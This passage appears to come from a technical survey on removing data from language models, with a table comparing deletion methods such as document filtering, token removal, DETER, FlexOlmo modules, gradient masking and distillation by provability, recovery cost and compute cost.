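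A teacher model's deletion certificate also covers the student distilled from it, as long as the deleted data play no part in the distillation, including the choice of text. When a deletion request is for specific documents, full retraining would take only 1.25 to 1.7 times as much computation as UNDO and would delete them exactly.

### The candidates compared

The entries on recovery come from different models, subjects and attacks, so they don't rank the methods against one another.

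| Method | Is deletion provable? | Is recovery costly? | Can it answer a request made after training? | What does it cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | Yes, for documents on the exclusion list, with a trustworthy record of the training data | It withstood 10,000 steps at one learning rate, but less at higher rates | Only by retraining | Under 1% more computation, and some harmless text |
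| Token removal | Only for the removed tokens, not for the documents they came from | 13 times as many tokens as RMU at 1.8 billion weights | Only by retraining | A small classifier, and some related knowledge |
| DETER | Not for the documents it suppresses; yes for the others it filters out | 20 times as many tokens as filtering, but only 2.09 million | By retraining, or from a checkpoint if suppression starts late | About 2% more training steps, and some related knowledge |
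| Separate modules (FlexOlmo) | Yes, for a whole module, if nobody tuned the router with it in place | Untested | Yes: at once for a whole dataset, or by retraining one module for a single document | 20 billion active weights per token, compared with 7 billion in the public model |
| Selective gradient masking | No, because some influence reaches the other weights | About the same as strict filtering, in a small model | Only for the subject chosen before training | 5–6% more computation |
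| Distillation after unlearning | Only if the teacher has a certificate and the deleted data play no part in distillation | Close to a model trained on filtered data, in small models | Yes | A new training run, or 60–80% of one with UNDO |
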